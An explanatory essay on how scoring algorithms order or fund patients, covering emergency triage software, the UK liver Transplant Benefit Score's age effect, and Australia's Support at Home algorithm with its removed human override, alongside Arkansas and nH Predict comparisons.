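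Suppose five people are waiting for one doctor, who spends 20 minutes with each. The fifth person will wait 80 minutes. If a nurse moves her to the front, she does not wait, but each of the other four waits 20 minutes longer. The five waits add up to 200 minutes in either order, so the move makes sense only if an 80-minute delay would harm her more than 20 extra minutes would harm the other four combined. Ordering a queue therefore requires staff to compare several patients, unlike answering an alert, which requires a judgement about only one.

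Errors in a score affect a queue differently from a fixed cut-off. If a score overestimates everybody's risk by the same amount, a fixed cut-off produces too many alerts, but the order of a queue stays the same. If it overestimates the risk in only one group, people in that group move up the queue and others move down. Those who move down may never find out, because nothing in their own condition or records has changed.

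### A triage aid for emergency nurses

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when they arrive. American emergency nurses commonly use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Taylor and colleagues studied TriageGO, software that recommends a level, at three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), the software showed the nurse a recommended level and a short written explanation, both based on the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical history and means of arrival. The nurse recorded whether they agreed and then assigned the level, so the software never placed a patient in the queue by itself.

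The researchers compared more than 170,000 visits from the six months before and the six months after the software was introduced. With the software, nurses were better at identifying patients who went on to die in hospital or need intensive care. They also put almost 9% fewer patients in the high-urgency group. This suggests that the sorting improved, because simply moving more people up would have caught more critically ill patients but made the group larger. The number of patients in level 3 fell by almost 20%, and the number in levels 4 and 5 rose by nearly half.

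Patients also moved through the departments faster. The critically ill gained most, reaching critical care more than two hours sooner, and the average time to discharge fell by as much as 82 minutes. Changing the order can reduce the total wait when some patients need less time with the doctor than others. The five people in the example waited 200 minutes in total in any order because they all took equally long. If one of them needed just five minutes, seeing that person first instead of last would cut the total to 140 minutes. Many departments treat minor cases in a separate, faster stream, so the growth of levels 4 and 5 may explain part of the saving.

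Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, rates this evidence as good, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and seasonal changes in how busy emergency departments are could have affected the results. Taylor and colleagues did not establish whether better sorting led to better health. Levin and Steinhart, who took part in the triage study, also have a commercial connection. An economic analysis of the tool that they wrote with colleagues, *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), lists the diagnostics company Danaher as their employer.

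Nurses who often agreed with the software did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. This could mean that following the software's recommendations helps, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the first group may instead have been better nurses, who knew when the software was right.

Under the new order, more older patients went into the high-urgency group and more younger ones into the low-urgency group. Shortness of breath became more common in the high-urgency group, and chest pain became more common in the low-urgency group. Chest pain often has a harmless cause but can also be a heart attack, so a department that adopts such a tool has good reason to check what later happens to the patients the tool moves down.

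The earlier way of ordering patients was not neutral either. In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven American hospitals. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent triage levels than White patients. But among patients with the same main symptoms, doctors later evaluated Black and Hispanic patients more intensively, which suggests that some of them had been more ill than their triage level implied. A tool trained on patients' outcomes could correct this pattern, while one trained on nurses' past decisions would tend to repeat it.

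### Who gets a place on a care programme

A score can also decide who gets extra help over the following months. For *Socially situated risk*, Nong and Adler-Milstein (2021) interviewed 19 administrators at 13 physician organisations in Michigan, which together represented more than 8,800 doctors. Six of the organisations had run an intensive programme for the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan. The programme offered home visits, care plans and help with coordination to people with several chronic illnesses, and initially enrolled about 1,500. The insurer calculated a risk score from past bills and sent each organisation a list of eligible patients.

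The administrators thought these lists, and similar ones from other insurers, included the wrong people. The quarterly data were already old when they arrived, so an expensive hospital stay could put a patient on the list even though doctors had since resolved the problem. One administrator described phoning people on the list and finding them on the golf course. Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that a score based on cost can underestimate the needs of people who get little care. The Michigan administrators complained partly of the opposite error, that past costs made some recovered patients look needy.

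The bills also left out much of what makes someone need a care manager, such as losing the relative who looked after them or having no way to get to appointments. Doctors often knew these things, but when one programme began, they could not add patients to the list. One administrator said it was hard to work with a practice when the insurer's choices made no sense to the practice, and several worried that doctors would stop taking part.

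Staff found two ways to improve the lists. Some organisations calculated a second score from clinical records and daily notices of hospital admissions and discharges, to see who was currently ill. Many insurers would not accept such a score for their programmes, but some let a doctor or care manager review the software's rating. For example, a doctor who knew that a patient's husband had just died could change her rating from low risk to high risk. These reviews took staff time but helped persuade doctors that the programme was worth their effort.

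These interviews are good evidence of how managers worked around a score they distrusted, but weaker evidence that the reworked lists were better, because Nong and Adler-Milstein did not compare how patients fared under the two methods and spoke to neither doctors nor patients. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* reports that software is generally more accurate and consistent than clinical opinion at estimating the risk of an emergency admission. The reworked lists could still have been better, because a doctor may be worse than software at predicting who will be admitted but better at spotting who could use a care manager's help.

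### When family doctors got the scores

The PRISM trial in Wales tested whether giving family doctors a ranking of their patients would reduce emergency admissions. The Welsh Government had commissioned the ranking software, which estimated each person's risk over the next year. It used 37 variables from hospital and family doctors' records and an index of local deprivation. Doctors could look up the scores on a secure website, which the NHS updated every month. The software sorted each practice's patients into four risk groups. The table below shows the default size of each group, which a practice could change. *Predictive risk stratification model*, the trial's protocol, describes the kind of care its designers intended for each group.

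| Risk group | Share of patients | In a practice of 8,000 | Care the designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | 0.5% | 40 | Individual case management |
| 3 | 4.5% | 360 | Organised management of chronic disease |
| 2 | 15% | 1,200 | Support for patients to look after themselves |
| 1 (lowest) | 80% | 6,400 | Prevention |

Snooks and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*. They used a stepped wedge design, in which practices gain access at different times, as Kaiser Permanente's hospitals did with their alerts, but in random order. Emergency admissions rose after doctors got the scores.

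This result is stronger than most of those on early warning scores because it comes from a randomised trial, and it went against the purpose of the software. The cause is less clear. A doctor who looks through a list of fragile patients may find problems that need hospital treatment, so some of the extra admissions could have been good for the patients. Doctors might also send people to hospital more readily after seeing a high score. Practices had two hours of training, a handbook, a help desk and advice from local doctors, but they decided for themselves how and when to use the scores.

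The possible gain was probably modest from the start. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* cites estimates for England that 5% of the population accounts for about half of emergency admissions, and that one admission in five is avoidable. If avoidable admissions are spread evenly, a perfect programme for the top 5%, the size of PRISM's groups 3 and 4 combined, would prevent about 10% of all emergency admissions. Existing programmes are far from perfect, and ranking patients cannot help much if the visits that follow do little good. The same article cites a 2015 review of 36 studies, which found that case management for vulnerable patients made no significant difference to deaths, total costs or use of health services.

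### The Transplant Benefit Score for livers

Patients compete most directly for donated organs, because a liver that goes to one person cannot go to another unless surgeons can split it. On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK liver waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered most livers donated after brain death to named patients on a single national list. Before that, a liver usually went to a regional transplant centre, which chose the patient.

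The designers of the UK's liver allocation scheme could have ranked patients by need (who would die soonest without a transplant), by utility (who would live longest with one) or by benefit (who would gain the most years of life from one). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared all three with the regional system. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life, so the UK chose it.

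The resulting Transplant Benefit Score ranks only some of the patients waiting for a liver. According to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers are offered first to patients who will die very soon without a transplant, then to a few smaller groups. A random draw sends about 90% of the livers that then reach the main adult list to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom the score ranks. The other 10% go to patients with less typical conditions, for whom the scheme does not use the score. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

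NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with that particular liver, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. In symbols:

Score = E[min(S₁, 5)] − E[min(S₀, 5)]

Here S₁ is how many years the patient would live with the transplant, S₀ is how many they would live without it, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The term min(S, 5) means that time beyond five years does not count. The compatible patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

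### Why a five-year limit disadvantages younger patients

Suppose two patients could both use the same liver. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 32 | 11 |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

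The man gets the liver, although the transplant would give the woman almost three times as many extra years. A ten-year limit would not change the order, because within that time he would gain nine years and she would gain seven. She would rank above him only if the limit were longer than 14 years.

Both patients would live past the five-year limit with a transplant, so the first part of the formula is 5 for each of them. Their order depends entirely on who would die sooner without one, which means a score designed to measure benefit is measuring urgency instead. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, reports the same effect in the real scores. Expected survival with a transplant is about 4.5 of the five years for most groups of patients, so it hardly affects the ranking.

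There is a case for ranking by urgency. If the woman can safely wait for the next liver and the man cannot, giving him this one may save both of them. The argument weakens if more urgent patients keep joining the list ahead of her, or if she becomes too ill for surgery while waiting. Waiting also does harm that a survival estimate leaves out, such as years of illness at an age when people build careers and families.

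Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2024 study as confirmation of the problem. It modelled scores for patients at Scotland's liver transplant unit, with some synthetic data added. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by the standard UK measure of liver disease, but the older group had a median score of 1,317 days and the younger group 706. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same (1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger), while predicted survival without one was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high. The researchers warned that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate, in which case some younger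 patients could be in more danger than their scores suggest.

Data from actual transplants support this. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that, before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* puts the later gap at 156 days. These figures show that the gap grew about fourfold, not that young people wait four times as long, as the BBC headline states.

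In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the authorities that a five-year cap would understate how much younger patients stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers as saying that they chose five years because longer-term data were not readily available, and suspect that the developers did not realise how large the effect of age would be.

### Cancer patients and the first correction

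In a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the score's strange results for people with liver cancer. The model predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, so cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. The scheme used separate formulas for the two groups, based on different sets of patients. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that nobody noticed the problem sooner because each formula could look reasonable alone.

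NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formulas in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the formula for patients without cancer. Neither change altered the five-year limit.

According to a reader's comment under the article by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues defended the scheme in *The Lancet*. They argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do less well after an early transplant, because the cancer can return. They also argued that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list.

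### The authorities' reply and the review

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system is saving lives. Its own monitoring gives some support to the claim about saving lives. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) found that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Results were clearly better in some years but no better in others, and the pandemic disrupted part of the period. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

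According to the 2024 study, the scheme reduced early deaths on the waiting list and made death rates there more equal between age groups. A defender of the score could call this fair, since older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, but suspect that this is because it estimates urgency better or uses a national list. Either feature could be kept even if the score treated age differently.

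The monitoring report also shows that the mix of ages among people receiving livers changed significantly, although it stayed much the same among people joining the list. The change in recipients therefore did not merely reflect a change in who needed a transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant has since reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood, describes the review's main recommendations in *NLOS*, its response to the draft report (September 2025). They include a simpler score based on need, with quality of life as one factor, and extra points for patients whom the score would otherwise disadvantage. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. In the Scottish data, younger and older patients were equally ill by the standard measure, so a score based mainly on that measure would remove much of the present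 gap. Using it would also mean no longer trying to predict who gains most from each liver, although the five-year limit had already defeated much of that purpose.

The new score was not yet in use as of the latest official update. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the doctors who had written to *The Lancet* about the score's implausible results.

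### Who can change the order

A triage nurse can change a patient's place in the queue in seconds, and change it again if the patient gets worse in the waiting room. The nurse can see many of the people who will wait longer as a result. In Michigan, a programme manager could correct a list only as far as the insurer allowed, and otherwise had to wait for the next quarter's data. Welsh practices had more freedom because they could ignore the PRISM scores or change the size of the risk groups.

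A patient's own doctor cannot move them up the waiting list for a liver. A *Financial Times* investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise, found no way for doctors to override the score and no way to appeal against it. A transplant centre can refuse a liver offered to its patient, and often does, but this only passes the liver to someone else. One patient received 34 offers in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

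Doctors keep some discretion over livers from donors who die because the heart has stopped, rather than by brain death. Each of these livers goes to a centre, which chooses among its own patients. They accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in that period, about a quarter. PSC Support calls this arrangement a lifeline for some of its members, because a centre can help a patient who is still waiting under the national score. The charity wants to keep it until a new national system has been shown to be fair.

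A committee called the Liver Advisory Group can change the national order. It writes the allocation policy, which another group within NHS Blood and Transplant approves (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). The committee can help patients who are disadvantaged by the score. Royal Free London, a hospital trust, describes how its work led to a new priority group for people whose chronic liver disease suddenly becomes critical. The trust says this could save hundreds of lives a year, but only 22 such patients joined the list in 2024/25, according to the monitoring report.

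A committee can weigh the claims of everyone on the list, which a doctor at the bedside cannot, but it works slowly. The cancer correction came more than four years after the scheme began. PSC Support, citing the draft review, says NHS Blood and Transplant had not made other agreed changes after more than five years, and wants computer systems that can carry out such decisions sooner.

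## What happens when care staff cannot overrule the result?

In Australia, software sets how much paid help an older person can get at home, and the assessor who interviewed them cannot change the result. The UK's liver score binds doctors in a similar way, but it ranks fewer than a thousand waiting patients. Australia's home care programme, Support at Home, had more than 390,000 people on ongoing packages at the end of June 2026, and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. These figures come from Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, which summarises an ABC News report.

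The programme began on 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act came into force. It has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* estimates that a result one level too high or too low changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

### From interview to funding level

An assessor interviews the older person using the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about their physical and mental abilities and their social situation. The questionnaire includes 11 established clinical tests, which the assessor uses where they apply. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. An assessment delegate then checks the assessor's work and makes the formal decision.

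The funding algorithm has three layers, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what a person can do for themselves, and the second covers how well their present help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their care more complex than that of similar people, using regression equations that give each factor a fixed numerical weight. The Aged Care Rules, which are part of the law, set out the first two layers, but an official wrote in October 2025 that they did not specify the equations.

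Assessors can also type notes, but officials told a Senate hearing in 2026 that the algorithm does not use them (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). Suppose a man's daughter cooks and washes for him now but will move away next month. If no question covers her plans, the assessor can record them only in the notes, and his funding level will be based on the help he has today. The notes help the assessor write his support plan, but the plan has to fit the funding.

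At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the staff were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, answered that the assessor's decision "is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers represent the person accurately. She said the delegate checks that the assessor has completed the form properly. By her account, staff still judge what a person can do, but not how much help that person should get.

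### How assessors lost the override

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022, Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. At that stage, assessors could override the result. From April 2023, the department ran a three-month national trial, which produced 22,002 assessments for refining the algorithm.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the national trial, mainly considering whether they were good enough to build an algorithm that would work alongside human funding decisions. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a period before it directly affected funding. The review's scope did not include whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

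The consultancy also found that some parts of the questionnaire had produced little data. Assessors had used two incontinence scales and a depression scale with fewer than 3% of participants each, probably because few people met the criteria for them. They seldom used the tests of memory and thinking until the department reminded them partway through. The trial therefore provided less evidence about people with dementia, for example, than one would expect from the total of 22,002. The department later revised the algorithm using more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which may have filled some of these gaps.

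Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. In mid-October 2025, officials were still exchanging emails about when an override would be allowed. The department published the updated manual, with the final instructions for assessors, on 31 October, the day before the programme began.

Under that manual, an assessor can set the result aside to recommend either short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. An assessor who recommends ongoing home support must accept the level the algorithm gives. In prepared answers to likely questions, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing wrote that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, though they could use culturally appropriate tests during the interview.

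The override button stayed in the software. It prompts the assessor for a reason. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor how often staff used the button and raise any misuse with them under their contracts. The obstacle is therefore legal and contractual. The government would have to change the rules to restore the power to override, but it would not have to rebuild the tool.

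### The government's reasons

Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told the Senate hearing that the old system was not working. Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20% to 25% of packages at level four, then the highest, but the share reached 60% in some parts of the country.

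A gap that large is hard to explain by differences in need alone, although the figures Pugh gave are not adjusted for need. Some areas have older or sicker populations, and in others people may have fewer relatives nearby to help. The figures also don't show whether assessors in the 60% areas were too generous or those elsewhere were too strict.

Pugh's other main argument, about cost, was that some people had received more funding than they needed and that A$4 billion had built up unspent in the old packages. Unspent money is weak evidence of over-assessment, because people may also fail to spend it when no provider can send a care worker. When an MP complained that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity.

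The government also stresses that the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* likewise describes a "rules-based algorithm". Fixed rules make the result predictable, because the same answers always produce the same level until someone changes the formula. They do not determine whether an assessor can overrule the result, since nurses can depart from NEWS2, which is also rules-based.

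A fixed formula also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the result. The official who wrote about the missing equations argued that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, later said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". Both descriptions can be accurate, because officials who hold the equations can trace how the algorithm reached a result, while an older person with only a decision letter cannot.

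### What assessors and designers object to

Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reports that assessors say the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. Lynda Henderson, who helped design it, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm. She objects to how the tool is used more than to the questionnaire, since a designer who expects assessors to be able to overrule the result can tolerate errors that become serious once the result is binding.

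The department has replied to such complaints that the algorithm depends on what assessors enter. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, told The Medical Republic in *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* that this misses the point, because the answers can be right and the result still wrong. An assessor can correct a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs, but only the department can fix a formula that gives stairs too little weight.

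There is little public evidence on how often the formula is wrong. According to the article in the Hindustan Times, the best way to develop such a tool would be to assess many people, record the services they received, and find out whether those services led to good outcomes. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Experts instead estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. The errors in the 11 clinical tests could compound when the tool combines them, as the article says they do, but they could also cancel out, so the number of tests does not show how inaccurate the final level is.

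Most published complaints concern people who got too little. *Crossbench to Rae* (2026), a February letter to the minister from MPs outside the main parties, says the tool also vastly over-assesses some people. People who receive too much have little reason to complain, so complaints probably understate this kind of error.

The interviews are another source of error. About 24% of assessments took place by phone, where an assessor cannot see how someone gets out of a chair. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two experienced former assessors described poor training, corner-cutting and unrealistic workloads. Two people are too few to show how common these problems were. But if the algorithm depends on assessors' input, as the department argues, their working conditions directly affect funding.

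By the time of the Senate hearing, older people and their families had asked for about 800 internal reviews under the new Act. The department had finished 181 and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13%. The algorithm may still have been wrong in some of the other 87%, because a reviewer who has to apply the same rules can correct a mistaken answer on the form but probably can't correct a level that follows from accurate answers. People who ask for a review are also not typical of everyone assessed, so the system's overall error rate could be higher or lower than 13%.

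### The changes of 2026

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners welcomed it, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) calls human oversight, transparency and review essential to protect older people. In June, HelloCare (2026) reported that Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, had introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion and give anyone assessed since November 2025 the right to seek reassessment. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits, higher prices and the way people contribute to costs among the problems that were too often speeding up older people's decline.

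The department meanwhile gave staff more ways to question a result but did not let them overrule it. Until the end of June, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it, even if someone then found a mistake. *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, in The Medical Republic, reports that under new training materials delegates could send an assessment back for changes from 29 June. The delegate could then see both the original and new levels. Professor Kathy Eagar, a prominent critic of the tool, called this a "workaround" that spared the department from admitting there was a problem.

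The change helps when the form contains a mistake. It may also tempt staff to adjust answers until the level looks right. A delegate who believes a woman needs level 5 cannot award it, but can ask the assessor to reconsider how much difficulty she has with washing. Each answer might be defensible, and the department would have no record that anyone had disagreed with the algorithm. An open override with a written reason would be easier to audit.

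In July, the department announced that assessors could also refer results to it if they believed them to be wrong. The Ombudsman later doubted that this was enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report. A referral leaves the decision with officials who have not met the person.

On 6 October, the department published information about how the funding algorithm calculates its results. Ten days later, the government announced a new way to review decisions in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to start in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

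### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate's

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and he made ten recommendations. The most important is to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

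Anderson's findings are about law, design and supervision. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically accurate or measure how often people got the wrong result. In remarks quoted by Orange City Life, he said that the department had failed to grasp important parts of the law it had designed, and perhaps still had not. He also concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. This is a serious criticism of a policy justified mainly by consistency, but it does not show that the old system was more accurate.

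Anderson found that the trials and consultations the department had cited in support of the tool concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation, and that nobody had meaningfully consulted people about the current model. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. It should have made this basic check, since it maintains that assessors' skill is the main safeguard against a wrong result.

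He welcomed the information published on 6 October but thought it unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an actual result. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. The commission had recommended plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. Separately, it had recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

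SocialMag (2026) describes one complaint in the report, about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Her case shows why a fixed priority is risky for someone whose condition is getting worse, since the answers it is based on may be out of date before help arrives. Her case alone cannot show that the priority algorithm ranked her wrongly, because the people ahead of her may have needed help even sooner.

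In November 2026, a Senate committee followed with an interim report containing 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment. The committee was due to finish that month but extended its inquiry to November 2027. Its chair, Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens, accused the government of rationing care. Labor senators, whose party is in government, said they would wait for the final report before commenting on the recommendations.

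The government has not agreed to restore the override. After the Ombudsman's report, Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, said they had heard that the system "isn't always getting it right" and promised to consider the report carefully. When the Senate committee reported, Rae defended the government's record by pointing to a doubling of the aged care budget to A$44 billion. More money could shorten the queue, but it would not change the level the algorithm gives a particular person.

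### Arkansas: when nurses lost control of home care hours

The American state of Arkansas had a similar dispute a decade earlier. Its Medicaid programme, public insurance for people with low incomes, pays for care workers to visit disabled and older people at home. Nurses used to assess each person and set their weekly hours of care using their own judgement. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to the assessment and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours.

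The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care hours cut from 56 to 32 a week, though her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could not change the algorithm's result. Arkansas defended the algorithm much as Australia later would, arguing that nurses had been inconsistent and that a formula would treat people with similar needs alike.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several people whose hours the state had cut. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour. In 2018, a trial judge ruled against the state's use of the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change. The courts objected to how Arkansas had introduced the algorithm, but did not rule out using software to set someone's hours. The state later replaced the algorithm.

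The lawsuits also exposed mistakes that no nurse had been able to correct. The software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. The Verge described an assessor who recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated. The answer was literally true, but a nurse with discretion would have known to ignore it.

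Australia has avoided one of Arkansas's weaknesses by requiring in law that the classification follow set criteria. This makes the algorithm harder to challenge on the ground that officials had no authority to use it. But restoring discretion now requires a change to the law, which the Ombudsman and the Senate committee have both requested.

### nH Predict: an override on paper

With nH Predict, staff were formally free to depart from the software's estimate. NaviHealth, owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, used the tool for older people in private Medicare plans who needed nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The tool predicted how long each patient would need to stay in a care facility by comparing them with past patients.

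In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the software predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so even one extra day would break the target. A case manager who often judged that patients needed longer would soon stand out. If staff did face such a target, they could not safely override the software often. Its result could then be nearly as binding as Australia's, while the company could still say that people made the decisions.

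UnitedHealth denies that it used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says the tool was a guide to help staff tell families and care providers what help a patient might need, and that coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. It also says the lawsuit over the tool has no merit.

Families of patients brought that suit in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the software in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care too early. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

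The families also claim that more than 90% of the denials patients appealed were overturned. Very few patients appealed, so this cannot be the error rate for all denials, although lawyers and reporters have sometimes presented it that way. The rate is still far above the 13% of finished reviews that changed a result in Australia. Part of the difference may be due to who chooses to appeal. Part may also be due to the reviewers' powers, since an American reviewer can consider whether the patient needs care, while an Australian reviewer has to work within the rules that produced the level. A low rate of successful reviews can therefore mean that the original decisions were good or that the reviewers had little power to change them.

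Since January 2024, private Medicare plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Guidance issued the following month by the federal agency that runs Medicare allows a plan to use software to predict a length of stay, but the plan cannot end care because of the prediction alone. Australia's rule is almost the reverse, because a delegate who decides on ongoing home support must follow the algorithm. But the Medicare rule would not by itself stop a manager from setting targets, so a regulator would need to examine how a company judges its staff as well as its written policy.

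### Does removing discretion make decisions fairer?

Removing discretion makes decisions more consistent only in the sense that the same answers lead to the same result. Whether it makes them fairer depends on how much assessors used to disagree and on how far the algorithm is from people's real needs. A standard formula combines the two:

Average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The average error shows whether decisions are too high or too low overall. The variance measures how much the decisions differ from each other. Squaring the errors makes a mistake of two levels count four times as much as a mistake of one.

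Take an invented woman who needs level 5, and suppose that each of the levels listed below is equally likely.

| How her level is set | Levels she might get | Average error | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors who disagree a little | 4, 5 or 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Assessors who disagree a lot | 2, 5 or 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Algorithm, same answers recorded each time | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
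| Algorithm, assessors record different answers | 3, 4 or 5 | −1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

The algorithm is a great improvement if the assessors it replaces disagree a lot. If they disagree only a little, it makes the woman being assessed worse off on average, although it treats everyone who gives the same answers alike. The last row is closer to the real system than the third, because assessors still decide what to record. A confident assessor who sees her at home may notice difficulties that a hurried one misses on the phone.

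The government has published evidence that the old decisions varied, but the regional figures do not show how much of the variation came from assessors. There is even less evidence about the algorithm's average error, which the Ombudsman did not try to measure. The evidence therefore does not show whether the binding system is more or less fair than the old one.

Despite this uncertainty, there are still some reasons to use a formula. When assessors have discretion, a family that knows how to argue may get more help than one that does not, and the assessor may never notice the difference. A shared formula also lets an agency correct the same mistake for everyone at once, as Arkansas could have done for people with cerebral palsy. But someone has to find the mistake first. In Arkansas it came out through a lawsuit, although the staff most likely to spot such a mistake are those who meet the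 people affected.

A binding result can also mean that people who know how to argue have an advantage after the assessment instead of during it. In Australia, a person has 28 days after receiving the decision to ask for a reconsideration. Someone with dementia who lives alone may be less likely to do so than someone with a determined daughter. An assessor allowed to correct the result during the assessment could help both of them.

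Equal treatment also protects people less when the questions suit them badly, because the formula may treat two people with the same recorded answers identically even though the answers describe one of them much less accurately. The department's answer on First Nations people relies on culturally appropriate tests, but assessors rarely used one such test, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, in the first half of the 2023 trial.

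Australia could let staff overrule the formula without returning to the old, largely unsupervised discretion. Its software already prompts staff for a reason when they override a result, and the department already monitors use of the override button. If the law allowed overrides for ongoing home support, officials could compare how often staff in each region raised or lowered a level, and investigate the outliers. It is unclear whether those overrides would bring decisions closer to people's needs, as trials of other scores have had mixed results.

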